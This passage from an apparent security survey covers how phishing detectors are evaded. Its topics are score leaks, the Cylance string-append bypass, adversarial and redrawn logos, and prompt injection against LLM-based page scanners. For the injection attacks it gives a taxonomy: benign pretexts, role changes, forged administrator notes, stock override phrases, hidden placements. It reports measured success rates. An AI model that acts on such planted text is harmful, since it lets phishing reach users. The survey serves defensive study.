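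These are reasonable grounds to doubt that a copy would stay accurate, but Proofpoint did not publish a test of how quickly one goes out of date. Some of what an attacker learns from a copy could stay useful for longer than five minutes, because the words that make an email look like ordinary business mail probably change slowly. An intermediate score can also help an attacker if the final verdict tends to agree with it.

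Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached their own servers, so that no returned message would carry the scores. Customers could also remove the header, which the company said would not affect detection. Removing it is more thorough, since an attacker with a mailbox at any customer could otherwise read the header on delivered mail. However, administrators and other mail tools can then no longer see the scores.

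### A favoured program in Cylance's antivirus

Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product that ran on customers' computers, so researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber could reverse-engineer it. According to KuppingerCole's *How to Train Your AI*, they found a second model that favoured certain kinds of software, such as popular games. Cylance had supposedly added it because the main model raised too many false alarms.

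Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) showed that this leniency could extend to malware. The researchers took strings from a game that the second model favoured and appended them to malicious programs. The strings did not affect how the programs ran, so the attacker did not have to rewrite them.

SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* reports that the product missed almost 90% of 384 malicious programs altered in this way, including all of the ten most common in May 2019. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, put the reported rate at about 85% and noted that the method worked only 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests. The difference matters little in practice, because an attacker whose first program fails can easily try another.

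Loeb (2019) notes in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight Cyber had not told Cylance before publishing. Cylance therefore had to respond with the attack already public. According to SecurityWeek, it played down the impact and prepared an update within about a week. On 7 September, more than seven weeks after the disclosure, Skylight Cyber wrote that the method still worked on the home edition.

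The case also shows the danger of fixing false alarms with exceptions. A vendor under pressure to stop flagging games can train a model to treat anything resembling a game as safe, and malware authors can then make their files resemble games. The product would be safer if it identified games by their developers' digital signatures, because adding strings to a malicious file does not give it a valid signature.

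### What secrecy costs and how long it lasts

Hiding scores is the easiest protection, and a vendor has little reason not to do it. It would have stopped the Proofpoint leak, but an attacker can still collect verdicts.

Limiting queries slows the copying, although Lei and colleagues argue that a limit also restricts ordinary use. An email gateway has to judge every message that arrives, and an attacker can send test messages from many accounts to many customers. The limit would also have to be low. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes a contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven models, and submitting a complete solution took only 70 queries. The organisers had found that a perfect score was possible with a few days of intense effort, including the search for the right edits, but an attacker can do most of that search on a surrogate. If the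 model runs on the attacker's own computer, the vendor cannot count the queries.

Keeping the model on a server protects its files and would have made the Chrome and Cylance extractions much harder. But the vendor has to pay for the computing, the user has to wait for an answer, and the product may have to send private pages or documents to the vendor. A server that fetches pages itself is also more exposed to cloaking. Splitting the work, as Chrome did in 2016, reduces these problems, but the server then examines only what the small local model selects. A vendor can reduce this reliance on the local model by also sending a random sample of low-scoring pages to the server, though this uses more computing and sacrifices some privacy.

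A product that has to run on the customer's computer can use obfuscation, which makes its code hard to follow. Liang and colleagues expect this to make extraction harder but not prevent it, because the attacker controls the machine and can watch the program run. Choosing longer phrases as features would not protect the hashes either, because the attacker can run ordinary text through the same phrase-extraction code to get a limited number of phrases to try.

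If the model varies across customers or recipients, a page tuned to evade one version may fail against another. But someone has to test every version for false alarms, and support staff have to explain why two colleagues received different verdicts on the same email. The versions also have to differ in the evidence they use. If they differ only in their weights, many evasions will probably transfer between them, as they did from Google's classifier to Bitdefender's.

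Frequent retraining has a similar limit, as the attacks on Chrome with outdated or missing weights show. It is more useful when the new training data include evasive pages. After Miao and colleagues retrained the image model on 50 of their altered pages, it caught all of the other 85. Blurring the screenshots before classification let the model catch 92 of the 135 without retraining. These results are promising, but the paper gives no false positive rate for either defence, and the team did not extract the retrained model and attack it again, which a real attacker would do. Vendors would also need to check each new version they ship for false positives.

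Keeping a model secret delays attackers, and the delay is most useful if the vendor uses it to change what the model relies on. Otherwise a patient attacker has to find a way to evade the model only once. The same product ships to every customer, and phishing kits can spread the method to people who could never have extracted the model themselves. Developers should therefore give their own testers the full model and assume that attackers will eventually have it too. Some defences still work when attackers have the model. For example, a monotonic classifier, in which harmless additions cannot make a file look less malicious, would have made the Cylance strings useless even if the vendor had published them.

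## Altering logos and page appearance

Hidden links and padding have little effect on a reference-based detector, because it classifies a page by what the visitor sees. *It Doesn’t Look Like Anything to Me* (Hao, Diwan and colleagues, 2024) found that only 27% of pages with SpacePhish edits got past PhishIntention, a successor to Phishpedia. To evade such a detector more often, an attacker has to change how the page looks without making the visitor suspicious.

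### From logo to verdict

PhishIntention and similar detectors reach a verdict in four steps:

1. The detector takes a screenshot of the page, and a neural network finds the logo and crops it.
2. A second network turns the cropped image into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar logos get similar vectors. PhishIntention adds information from optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text in images.
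3. The detector compares this vector u with the vector v of each stored logo, using the cosine similarity (u · v) / (|u| |v|). The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.
4. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the detector assigns the page to that logo's brand and checks the domain. PhishIntention also checks whether the page asks for credentials.

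Suppose a fake PayPal page at payp0l.com has a logo whose similarity to a stored PayPal logo is 0.93. PhishIntention's threshold in Hao and colleagues' tests was 0.87, so the detector recognises PayPal, finds that PayPal does not own the domain and flags the page. The attacker then alters the logo until its highest similarity to any stored logo is 0.81, which widens the angle between the logo vectors only from about 22 to 36 degrees. The detector now finds no matching brand, so it never checks the domain and the page passes.

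The detector lets unknown logos through because most companies are not on its list of brands (277 in PhishIntention's case). Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would catch the altered logo, but it would also match the logos of more unrelated companies. False matches are already a problem at higher thresholds. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Phishpedia with a threshold of 0.83 on 2,500 snapshots of 100 popular legitimate sites. Phishpedia flagged 16% of them, often because it mistook an unlisted brand for a listed one. Each site appears 25 times, so a few logos may account for many of the false matches. PhishIntention, which also checks for a login form, flagged none of the snapshots.

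### Small changes computed by a generator

Attackers can lower the similarity by changing many pixels slightly, as Miao and colleagues did against Chrome's image model. In *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network, called a generator, to produce such changes for any logo. The generator receives a logo and outputs a change for each pixel. The program then scales the changes to keep them small and adds them to the logo.

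During training, a fixed logo-identification model estimated the probability that the altered logo belonged to each of 181 brands. Lee and colleagues capped these probabilities at 0.5 and trained the generator to move the model's estimates towards the capped values. The models accepted a match only at probabilities above 0.8, so a logo whose highest probability was 0.5 counted as unknown.

The team tested two image transformers, ViT and Swin, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They also tested two versions of the Siamese network used in Phishpedia, one hardened against attack. They set each model's threshold so that the model wrongly matched 0.1% of logos from unlisted brands.

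Here, the attack success rate is the share of altered logos that the model assigned to no listed brand. It reached 95% when the generator had been trained against the same model. For an attacker who does not know which model the product uses, the best choice is a generator trained against ViT, which succeeded at least 42% of the time against each of the four models. These rates slightly overstate the attack's effect because they include logos that the model would have missed even without alteration. Refusals and broken outputs do not affect these rates or the other success rates for visual detectors below.

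Lee and colleagues tested whether people notice the changes by showing 30 university students pairs of logos for five seconds each. The students rated each pair on a scale where 5 meant "similar". When the pair was an original and its altered version, 66% of the ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 95% for identical pairs. The students therefore noticed some differences, but phishing victims do not usually see the original beside the fake.

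The 95% figure applies to logos on their own. When Hao and colleagues placed 2,057 of Lee and colleagues' altered logos on complete pages, only 113 of the pages (5.5%) got past PhishIntention. The test was hard for the attack because the generator had not trained against PhishIntention and the detector had to find and crop each logo itself. Hao and colleagues also had a competing attack to promote, but Ji and colleagues also found only a modest effect. They put altered logos on screenshots of 110 brands' own pages and paired the screenshots with misspelled web addresses. Logos from a ViT-trained generator lowered Phishpedia's detection rate from 68% to 53%, and PhishIntention's from 24% to 20%.

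### Other fonts and redrawn symbols

Hao and colleagues' attack, LogoMorph, makes large changes to a logo while preserving its meaning. A visitor who sees "PayPal" in the usual colours may not notice a different font, but the detector's vector for the logo changes considerably.

LogoMorph replaces the font of a logo's text, keeping the spelling, colours and capitals. From a database of 2,556 fonts, it picks those most similar to the original that still fall below the detector's similarity threshold. For each of 15 brands, at least 362 fonts fell below it. Hao and colleagues placed the 200 best candidates per brand on phishing pages. All 200 got past PhishIntention for Bank of America, Outlook and Spotify, but only 37 did for PayPal. Many of the PayPal candidates differed enough from the original logo but were too close to another version of it on PhishIntention's list.

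Symbols are harder to alter because there is no ready-made collection of alternatives. LogoMorph uses a diffusion model, which learns to create images by gradually removing noise. The team trained it on 3,061 logos and then on each target brand, using this loss, which training tries to minimise:

L = L_image + β · max(0, s − 0.7)

L_image measures how well the model reproduces the style of the brand's logos, and s is the similarity that PhishIntention's network computes between the generated logo and the original. The second term penalises any similarity above 0.7, well below the threshold of 0.87. The weight β starts very small and grows during training, so the model learns to draw a convincing logo before it learns to evade the detector.

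The share of tested full pages that PhishIntention let through ranged from 44% for Outlook's symbol to 100% for Amazon's and PayPal's. For logos that combined altered text with an altered symbol, it was between 25% and 76%, perhaps because the combination gave the detector more to match. These results assume the attacker has the detector, but many of the pages also evaded other detectors. For 17 of 18 brands, at least 80% of the pages that evaded PhishIntention also evaded Phishpedia. The share that evaded VisualPhishNet, which compares whole screenshots, ranged from none of the Netflix pages to all of those for AT&T, Instagram and LinkedIn.

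Altering text logos takes little computation, while altering symbols takes a moderate amount. Finding an altered text logo took about 3.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. Training the diffusion model for symbols took one to two days per brand on a graphics processor, after which it produced a new symbol in about half a second.

### What people notice

Hao and colleagues showed screenshots of LogoMorph pages to 100 people and ordinary phishing pages to another 50, mixing in an equal number of legitimate pages. The participants knew they were looking for phishing but could not see the web addresses. They recognised 59% of the LogoMorph pages as phishing, compared with 45% of the ordinary phishing pages. The two groups recognised legitimate pages about equally well (79% and 75%), so the first group was probably not just more suspicious.

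The paper describes the altered pages as slightly more noticeable. Participants missed 55% of the ordinary phishing pages and 41% of the altered ones, so the altered pages deceived about a quarter fewer people. That difference matters to an attacker, but if every altered page evades the detector, the change is still worthwhile whenever the detector would have blocked more than a quarter of the ordinary pages. Participants may have noticed things other than the logo. Only 23% of those who correctly identified a page as phishing mentioned the logo, while 36% mentioned features that the original phishing page already had, such as its layout or typos.

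In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) studied changes to the rest of the page. Half of their 470 US participants judged a mix of legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages, four kinds of phishing page that the team had altered to evade a random forest, and real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial visual detector. Each person saw 15 screenshots, and the instructions again mentioned phishing.

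| Phishing page | Share recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Background image added | 50% |
| Small images added at the bottom | 53% |
| Password visible as the user types | 56% |
| Typos added | 85% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |

Only the last two rows differ significantly from the first. Just 4% of the coded comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background, though it changed far more of the screen than a typo did. These results fit the idea of perceptual asymmetry, since an attacker can make a large visual change that affects the model but means little to a visitor.

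Participants who said they sometimes or often visited a brand's site were slightly more likely to misjudge a page carrying that brand. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may reflect overconfidence.

The real evasive pages were easier to recognise than ordinary phishing, but the evasion itself may not be the cause. People who commented on these pages mentioned problems with the text, the layout or what the page asked for more often than the logo. The pages also covered only eight of the 15 brands, so the comparison is less exact.

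### What criminals do

The real pages came from *“Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients”* (2023), in which Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined phishing pages that had evaded a security company's detector. The gradients in the title guide many laboratory attacks, including the one on Chrome's image model. According to Yuan and colleagues, the company's detector missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in one month, and 100 evasive pages from July 2022, when examined more closely, showed simple tactics such as blurry logos and added background patterns. Ji and colleagues report that the phishers also stretched logos and restyled company names.

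This is good evidence that simple tactics work, but weaker evidence that criminals never use sophisticated ones. The sample contains only pages that one company failed to detect, and a person inspecting them can easily spot a blurry logo but may overlook tiny pixel changes.

Ji and colleagues provide newer and much broader evidence from 451,514 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. They gave each detector an updated list of brand logos. Phishpedia caught 88% of the pages that imitated listed brands, and PhishIntention caught 66%. When the team included pages that imitated unlisted brands, the rates fell to 70% and 53%. Attackers can therefore often avoid these detectors by imitating a less famous brand, without altering the logo or page.

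The team also inspected 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. Among Phishpedia's misses, 26% had logos that looked like the real ones, 19% used outdated logos, 16% put the logo on a different background, 9% had no logo and 6% had a recoloured one. Only 1% used a different font, so LogoMorph's main method for text was rare in practice.

Some of these misses may have been accidental, since a phisher who uses an old phishing kit may have an outdated logo without knowing that it helps. Ji and colleagues think some attackers may deliberately adjust logos to stay below the threshold, because many of the intact-looking logos had similarities of 0.6–0.83. But poor image quality or a missing logo version could also explain those scores.

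Ji and colleagues compared simple changes with computed ones, using the screenshots and misspelled addresses described above. The table gives the share of pages that each detector caught.

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 24% |
| Pixel changes from Lee and colleagues' generator (ViT) | 53% | 20% |
| Different capitals | 36% | 11% |
| Different font | 35% | 13% |
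| Blurring | 32% | 9% |
| Different colours | 18% | 12% |
| Removal | 11% | 1% |

PhishIntention did badly even on unaltered screenshots, probably because many of them showed home pages that did not ask for credentials. The table's rows are not exactly comparable, since a logo without text has no font to change, but every simple change reduced detection more than the generator did. An attacker can recolour or blur a logo in seconds with an image editor, and has little reason to train a neural network if that is enough. However, Ji and colleagues did not run a user study, and some of these changes, especially removing the logo, might make the page less convincing.

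### Retraining and updating the logo list

Retraining on altered logos works well until the attacker adapts. Lee and colleagues retrained ViT after replacing 30%, 50% or 70% of its training logos with altered versions, which cut the attack success rate from above 80% to below 20%. They then trained a new generator against each retrained model. The success rate rose to 90%, 80% and 60% respectively, so training on more altered logos helped but did not stop the attack.

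Hao and colleagues found that retraining alone was not enough against LogoMorph, since PhishIntention still missed 45% to 100% of new altered pages, depending on the brand. They then added altered logos to the detector's stored list so that it could match new fakes against earlier ones. The attack success rate fell below 10% for 12 of 18 brands. False alarms on 21,974 harmless pages rose only from 17 to 23, a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

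This second defence is more promising, but it failed for brands whose logos contain no text. DHL pages still got through 68% of the time, and AT&T pages 94%. The test logos also came from the same batches as those added to the list. An attacker with the new list could generate logos that match nothing on it, which Hao and colleagues did not test.

Adding new and old versions of genuine logos to the reference list is simpler, and evidence from real phishing supports it more strongly. When Ji and colleagues added 103 images to a list of 3,064 logo images, Phishpedia's detection rate on pages imitating listed brands rose from 74% to 88%. PhishIntention's rate barely changed, so its misses must have had other causes. A larger list takes longer to search, but a vendor should fix these gaps before spending money on defences against computed attacks.

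### Reading the text

A detector that reads the company's name can sometimes recognise a logo whose shape has changed. Ji and colleagues describe a case in which PhishIntention, which uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read text, gave a fake Facebook logo a similarity score of 0.92. Phishpedia, which lacks OCR, gave the logo 0.78 and failed to detect it.

Reading text with OCR also makes it harder for an attacker to prepare logos on a surrogate model. Hao and colleagues used a surrogate without OCR to prepare pages against PhishIntention. Only 2% of the PayPal pages and 8% of the LinkedIn pages got through, though the surrogate also differed from PhishIntention in other ways. All of the Instagram pages got through, so OCR does not protect every text logo. LogoMorph can also search for fonts that change the OCR features, because these features describe how the lettering looks as well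 as what it spells.

A detector could instead convert the logo to plain text and look up the name, so changing the font would have no effect as long as the name remained readable. PhishLLM similarly turns the logo into a description for its language model. A multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, could also use the wording and layout of the whole page. None of these studies tests such a model on altered logos, so its advantage is plausible but unproven. A model that interprets text in images may also follow instructions hidden in them.

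### Login forms with no recognised brand

In the payp0l.com example, the altered logo works because the detector treats an unknown brand as harmless. A product could instead treat a page as suspicious if it asks for a password and shows no recognised brand. This would remove much of the attacker's benefit from altering or deleting a logo.

However, local shops, clubs, schools and small companies all have login pages, and few of them will be on a list of famous brands. If 3% of a million harmless pages were of this kind, the rule would flag 30,000. The rule is therefore suitable only for selecting pages for slower checks, such as looking up the domain's age or searching the web for the company's name.

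The rule would also miss phishing pages without a login form. In a sample of 4,190 phishing pages, one from each group of similar screenshots, Ji and colleagues report that 2,155 had no element for entering credentials. Some phishing pages use a QR code instead, and others may show the form only after the visitor clicks a button.

PhishIntention can miss phishing pages because it relies too heavily on login forms. Of its 1,000 inspected misses, 377 had a genuine-looking logo that the detector had located correctly. All but 28 of these pages failed another check, such as the one for a login form. A safer design would check the domain of any page with a recognised logo, even without a login form, and would treat a form as suspicious when the brand is unknown. This would bring back some of the false alarms that PhishIntention avoids, so the product should send flagged pages without a form for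 further examination instead of blocking them.

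## Hidden instructions to language models that check websites

A detector that reads the word "PayPal" on a page can recognise the brand in almost any font, but if the detector is a language model, it also reads everything else the attacker has written there. In a prompt injection, the attacker might hide a sentence on the fake login page at payp0l.com that describes the page as a university's phishing exercise. A model that accepts this description will let the page through.

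### Why a model can mistake the page for its instructions

A language-model scanner typically sends the model the developer's instructions, then the page's address and HTML, and often a screenshot. The model processes all of this as one sequence. Markers label each part, for example as the developer's instructions, a user's message or the output of a tool such as a browser. The model is trained to give these parts different levels of authority, but nothing outside the model enforces this.

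Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models track the labels. They trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to infer from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Each training passage was ordinary web text repeated under every label, so the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The probe classified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% without any labels, and 85% when the team labelled the whole conversation as a user's message. The model evidently identified its reasoning by style, and the label had little effect.

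An attacker can imitate a style. When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests, models complied 61% of the time. When a second model rewrote the forged reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, compliance fell to 10%. The experiment used chat requests, not web pages, but it is good evidence that models treat text as more authoritative because of its style.

Role confusion explains how a model can treat text on a page as an instruction. It explains less well why a model would accept a page's claim to be a university exercise, because the model can correctly identify the claim as page text and still treat it as true. Most websites describe themselves truthfully, and a scanner has to use some of their content. Even a model that never followed instructions on a page would therefore have to assess whether the page's text was true.

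### What the planted text does and where it goes

Koide and colleagues classify these attacks by the effect the attacker wants and by the place where the text is hidden. They describe five main techniques:

| Technique | What the planted text does | Result the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Benign pretext | Claims that the page is for teaching, research, testing or design work | A "not phishing" verdict |
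| Role change | Gives the model another role, such as a trusting user or a faulty classifier | A "not phishing" verdict |
| Triggered refusal | Includes material that the model or a content filter is likely to reject | No verdict |
| Corrupted output format | Asks for another language, other field names or another file format | An answer the product cannot read |
| Flooding | Asks for a very long or awkward answer, such as a copy of the whole page | A late, incomplete or broken answer |

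Two techniques make these instructions more effective. Stealth encoding hides the text from visitors, for example with tiny letters or a colour close to the background. Parser boundary confusion adds fake end markers, so that the text after them seems to be outside the untrusted page.

The attacker can put the text in six places:

- the page's metadata, such as its title and description
- scripts and comments in the source code
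- elements that the browser does not display
- visible parts of the page that people tend to overlook, such as small print
- images and other embedded resources
- the web address

The best place to hide an instruction depends on what the scanner reads. A comment in the source code has no effect on a scanner that uses only screenshots, while text inside an image gets past a filter that searches the HTML. Most scanners receive the URL, but it has little room for a message. Visitors can see the URL too, but many never check the address bar, and those who do may notice only a familiar name at the start.

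### The test on 2,000 pages

To measure how well the techniques work, Koide and colleagues built copies of the login pages of the ten brands that phishers imitated most in the second quarter of 2025, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They wrote 25 messages: five pretexts, eight role changes, four refusal triggers, five format changes and three flooding requests. They assumed no knowledge of the scanner's prompt when writing them.

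The team put each message in eight positions on each brand's page, which made 2,000 pages. Two positions were in the metadata, two were in comments, and one was in an element the browser did not display. The others were faint text at the top of the page, a transparent graphic, and tiny lettering in an image at the bottom.

Four models then judged every page from its HTML, a screenshot and an address made of random letters. A minimal prompt asked whether the page was a phishing site. A detailed prompt described common phishing tactics and told the model to check the domain, the page's appearance and the source code. Both prompts required an answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Before the team added any messages, all four models correctly flagged all ten pages in five trials with each prompt.

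The attack success rate here is the share of pages for which the model did not return a valid "phishing" verdict. If y is the verdict for page i and N is the number of pages, the rate is:

ASR = (number of pages with yᵢ ≠ true) / N

Refusals and broken outputs therefore count as successes.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% |
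| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% |

The detailed prompt helped GPT-5 a great deal and also reduced its false alarms on the 250 little-visited legitimate sites from four to two. The team's own defence, InjectDefuser, lowered attack success rates further for all four models.

Grok 4 Fast failed on 222 more pages with the detailed prompt than with the minimal one. The success rate of pretexts rose only from 97.3% to 99.8%, which accounts for about ten of these pages, so the other techniques must have caused most of the increase. A longer prompt does not necessarily make a scanner safer.

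The overall rates average over good and bad messages, but a phisher can use the best one. Against GPT-5 with the minimal prompt, pretexts succeeded on 58.3% of their pages, compared with 39.9% overall. Position mattered too. Faint text at the top of the page worked only 5.2% of the time against GPT-5, so the other seven positions must have averaged about 45%.

Koide and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds compared with attacks that imitate less familiar brands. The models easily recognize these ten brands, and a random address is an obvious warning sign. But the copies' links and scripts pointed to dummy local files, which helped the attacker by fitting the claim that a page is only an exercise. In one answer, GPT-5 accepted a claim of academic research partly because the links and scripts looked harmless, even though it identified the address as unrelated to the brand.

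A smaller test on 25 real phishing pages addresses this weakness. All four models flagged every unaltered page. The team then planted pretexts, role changes and flooding requests in the metadata, in scripts and comments, and in visible content, producing 225 altered pages. The attacks still worked. Every model was most vulnerable with the minimal prompt, and the detailed prompt helped only partly. This time the detailed prompt also helped Grok 4 Fast, so the harm it did to that model's results on the copied pages may depend on the choice of messages or pages.

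### When a refusal counts as a success

Counting every invalid answer from the model as a successful attack makes sense only if the product then lets the page through. If the product holds the page instead, the attacker gains at most a delay.

GPT-5 failed on 797 pages with the minimal prompt. Judging by the rates for the separate techniques, about 461 of these pages carried pretexts or role changes, and about 336 carried messages meant to cause a refusal, a broken format or an overload. If a product held all the pages in the second group, the attack success rate would fall from 39.9% to about 23%. The split is approximate, because a role change can also produce an unreadable answer, and a message meant to cause an overload can lead to a wrong verdict.

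Failing closed would therefore stop many of the attacks but do little against pretexts, which worked best. A pretext usually produces a valid but wrong answer, so the product detects no error.

The difference is even clearer in a separate test that Koide and colleagues ran on web addresses. They left the ten pages unaltered and tried each of five short messages in each of four parts of the address, which gave 200 combinations. Three messages were pretexts, and two were stock phrases for overriding a model's instructions. The attack success rates again include refusals and errors.

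| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 33.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the minimal prompt, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick failed at similar rates but in different ways. All 40 of GPT-5's failures came from one stock phrase, which made it refuse every time. A product that held any page for which the model gave no verdict would have held all 40. This policy would have helped little with Llama, which rarely refused and mostly returned wrong verdicts. Most of Grok's failures were errors from a content filter that misclassified the stock phrase as an attempt to misuse the model.

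An answer can also be correct but unusable by software. When one message asked GPT-5 to reply as a police dog, the model put a bark in the verdict field, although its explanation correctly pointed to the copied branding and the unrelated domain. A human analyst would have understood the warning, but a program built to read "true" or "false" would have found no verdict.

### Why pretexts work better than commands

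Pretexts work well partly because developers have trained their models to resist the best-known commands. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on security logs, the records of network traffic that analysts search for attacks. They asked GPT-4o mini to classify the records and added text to 120 malicious ones in each condition. An attack counted as a success only if the model labeled the record "benign", not if it refused to answer. A direct order to ignore earlier instructions and call the record harmless never worked. A fake note from a security administrator saying that the record was already approved worked 68% of the time.

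Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated model based on earlier findings, and it predicted the opposite, that the direct orders would work 92% of the time. Apart from this simulation, they tested only one small model, but their result suggests that resistance to the most famous phrases is a poor way to judge a scanner.

A pretext also gives a page's warning signs an innocent explanation, so the attacker does not have to hide them. For example, a claim to be a training exercise explains why a page at payp0l.com has PayPal's logo and a password form. A command to change the verdict, by contrast, has no place on a bank's login page and can itself be a sign of tampering.

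A model that takes the claim at face value is giving it too much weight. By Bayes' rule, a claim should change the odds that a page is harmless as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(claim | harmless) / P(claim | phishing)

Suppose a model assigns a page a 95% probability of being phishing, so the odds that it is harmless are 1 to 19. The page also contains a claim that it is a phishing exercise. If the model treats that claim as 50 times as likely on a harmless page as on a phishing page, the odds become 50 to 19, a 72% probability that the page is harmless. (The numbers are invented.) But phishers can easily add the claim, and very few harmless pages include it. Once phishers use the trick, the claim should be about as likely on a phishing page as on a harmless one, or more likely, so it should not count in the page's favor.

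Koide and colleagues found that models trusted mentions of a university or a security team and accepted explanations in the HTML without checking them. Their role changes were also indirect, asking the model to judge the page as someone in a hurry or delighted by a prize, or claiming that the scanner was in a debugging mode, rather than ordering a "not phishing" verdict.

Experiments on phishing emails are more reassuring. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues added a one-line instruction to 1,000 phishing emails. GPT-4o then labelled 4.2% of the emails safe, compared with 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12.3% for Grok-3. The models may have missed some of these emails even without the instruction. The team excluded answers without a clear verdict, so the rates are not directly comparable with those for phishing pages.

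The same team tried six kinds of injected line, including false context and false authority, on 189 emails that GPT-4o had rewritten in more professional language. The rewriting alone got 4.2% of the emails past GPT-4o and 12.7% past Claude Sonnet 4. With the added lines, these rates fell to 1.1% and 2.9%, so the injections seem to have made both models more likely to flag the emails. Grok-3's miss rate rose from zero to 1.6%.

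One possible reason is that all six lines named the desired verdict and began with a conspicuous label in brackets. However, the false administrator notes in the log study had a similar form and still worked. Those notes went to a smaller model with a different task, so it is unclear from these studies how much the wording matters. Vendors need to test both crude and plausible messages on the model they intend to use.

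### Text in screenshots

Unlike hidden text in the HTML, text in an image works only if the model can make out the letters, which is why better vision can make a scanner more vulnerable. If r is the share of planted texts that a model reads and f is the share of those that it acts on, the attack success rate is:

ASR = r × f

Suppose an older model reads only 10% of faint texts but acts on 80% of those, for a success rate of 8%. A newer model that reads 90% and acts on 30% has a rate of 27%. The newer model resists injection much better and is still easier to attack with faint text. (These numbers are also invented.)

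In the test on 2,000 pages, text that the browser did not display generally worked better than text on the screen. Gemma 3 rarely acted on text inside images, and Koide and colleagues suggest that it could not read the text well enough. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), at most 10% of the attacks worked when the researchers blended a message into a picture pixel by pixel, because the model often failed to detect the words.

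The faint text was also in the HTML, so the 5.2% success rate against GPT-5 does not isolate the effect of seeing it on the page. Koide and colleagues tested that more directly with two tasks that use only a screenshot. The model had to decide whether a page asks for credentials, as the research detector PhishLLM does, or name the brand, a step in two others, KnowPhish and PhishAgent. Koide and colleagues recreated these steps themselves, so the results do not measure the complete detectors. They planted four messages in a near-background colour on each of the ten brands' pages and counted any wrong or unusable answer as a successful attack.

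| Model | Credential check | Brand extraction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Grok 4 Fast | 7.5% (3 of 40) | 5.0% (2 of 40) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 2.5% (1 of 40) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.5% (1 of 40) | 2.5% (1 of 40) |

Some models named a university or company mentioned only in the planted text, and others answered in the wrong language or as a dog. Any of these errors can disable a reference-based detector. If the model names an invented university as the brand on a page that imitates PayPal, the detector never compares the page's domain with PayPal's. An attacker can get the same result by altering the logo.

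Koide and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 did worse than the weaker models at naming brands because it detects more detail and uses more of the context. This is plausible, but with only 40 pages, the difference between five failures and one could easily be chance.

Separating the page's text from the instructions had worked well in an earlier test of PhishLLM, which used GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues added a sentence to each page telling the model to answer that the page did not ask for credentials. This lowered the share of credential pages the model recognised by 89 percentage points. When they put the page's text between markers and told the model to ignore any instructions there, the share fell by only one point. A tiny false domain name inside a logo also reduced performance by only one point, because the prompt told the model to choose the most popular brand if several seemed possible.

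PhishLLM could use markers because a separate program had already turned the screenshot into text. If a multimodal model reads the screenshot directly, the developer cannot put markers around the individual words. The warning in PhishLLM's prompt also covered only instructions, not false claims about the page's purpose.

### Newer models

All four models in the phishing-page test date from 2025, and no independent team appears to have repeated the test on such pages, so its rates are not reliable estimates for the models that vendors can buy now.

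*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tests newer models on a different task. Its attack places text in an image to make an AI agent call a tool of the attacker's choice, and only a call to that tool counts as a success. With large, high-contrast text, the attack worked 47% of the time on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When the text almost matched the colour of the page, it never worked on either model. With letters eight pixels high, it worked 7% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% on GPT-5.5.

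Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more vulnerable. Low contrast made little difference to it, and the attack worked between 65% and 88% of the time across the fixed font sizes. The other two models may have been unable to read the faint text, or they may have read it and ignored it. The attack also took many attempts, with a median of 17 steps when it succeeded against Claude. Most phishers would get less feedback than that from a scanner, so the rates are a poor guide to how often one hidden message would fool a phishing detector. They show, however, that current models differ greatly in how they handle small and faint text. A vendor that changes its model needs to repeat these tests even if the rest of the product stays the same.

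Attackers have also begun to try such messages. Koide and colleagues searched a public database of scanned websites for malicious pages with typical injection phrases and found no clear examples. By June 2026, however, Scholten and Filar reported in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection their email security company, Sublime, was seeing in real attacks was meant to make AI security tools judge the attack harmless.

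## Hidden instructions found in real scams, phishing and malware

Since mid-2025, security companies have published a small but steady number of examples of hidden instructions in real attacks. The planted text alone doesn't prove that the attacker meant it for a security tool or that it ever changed a verdict. The intended target is obvious in some examples and a guess in others, and none of the best-known cases comes with proof that the text got an attack past a product in use.

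### Messages planted in malware

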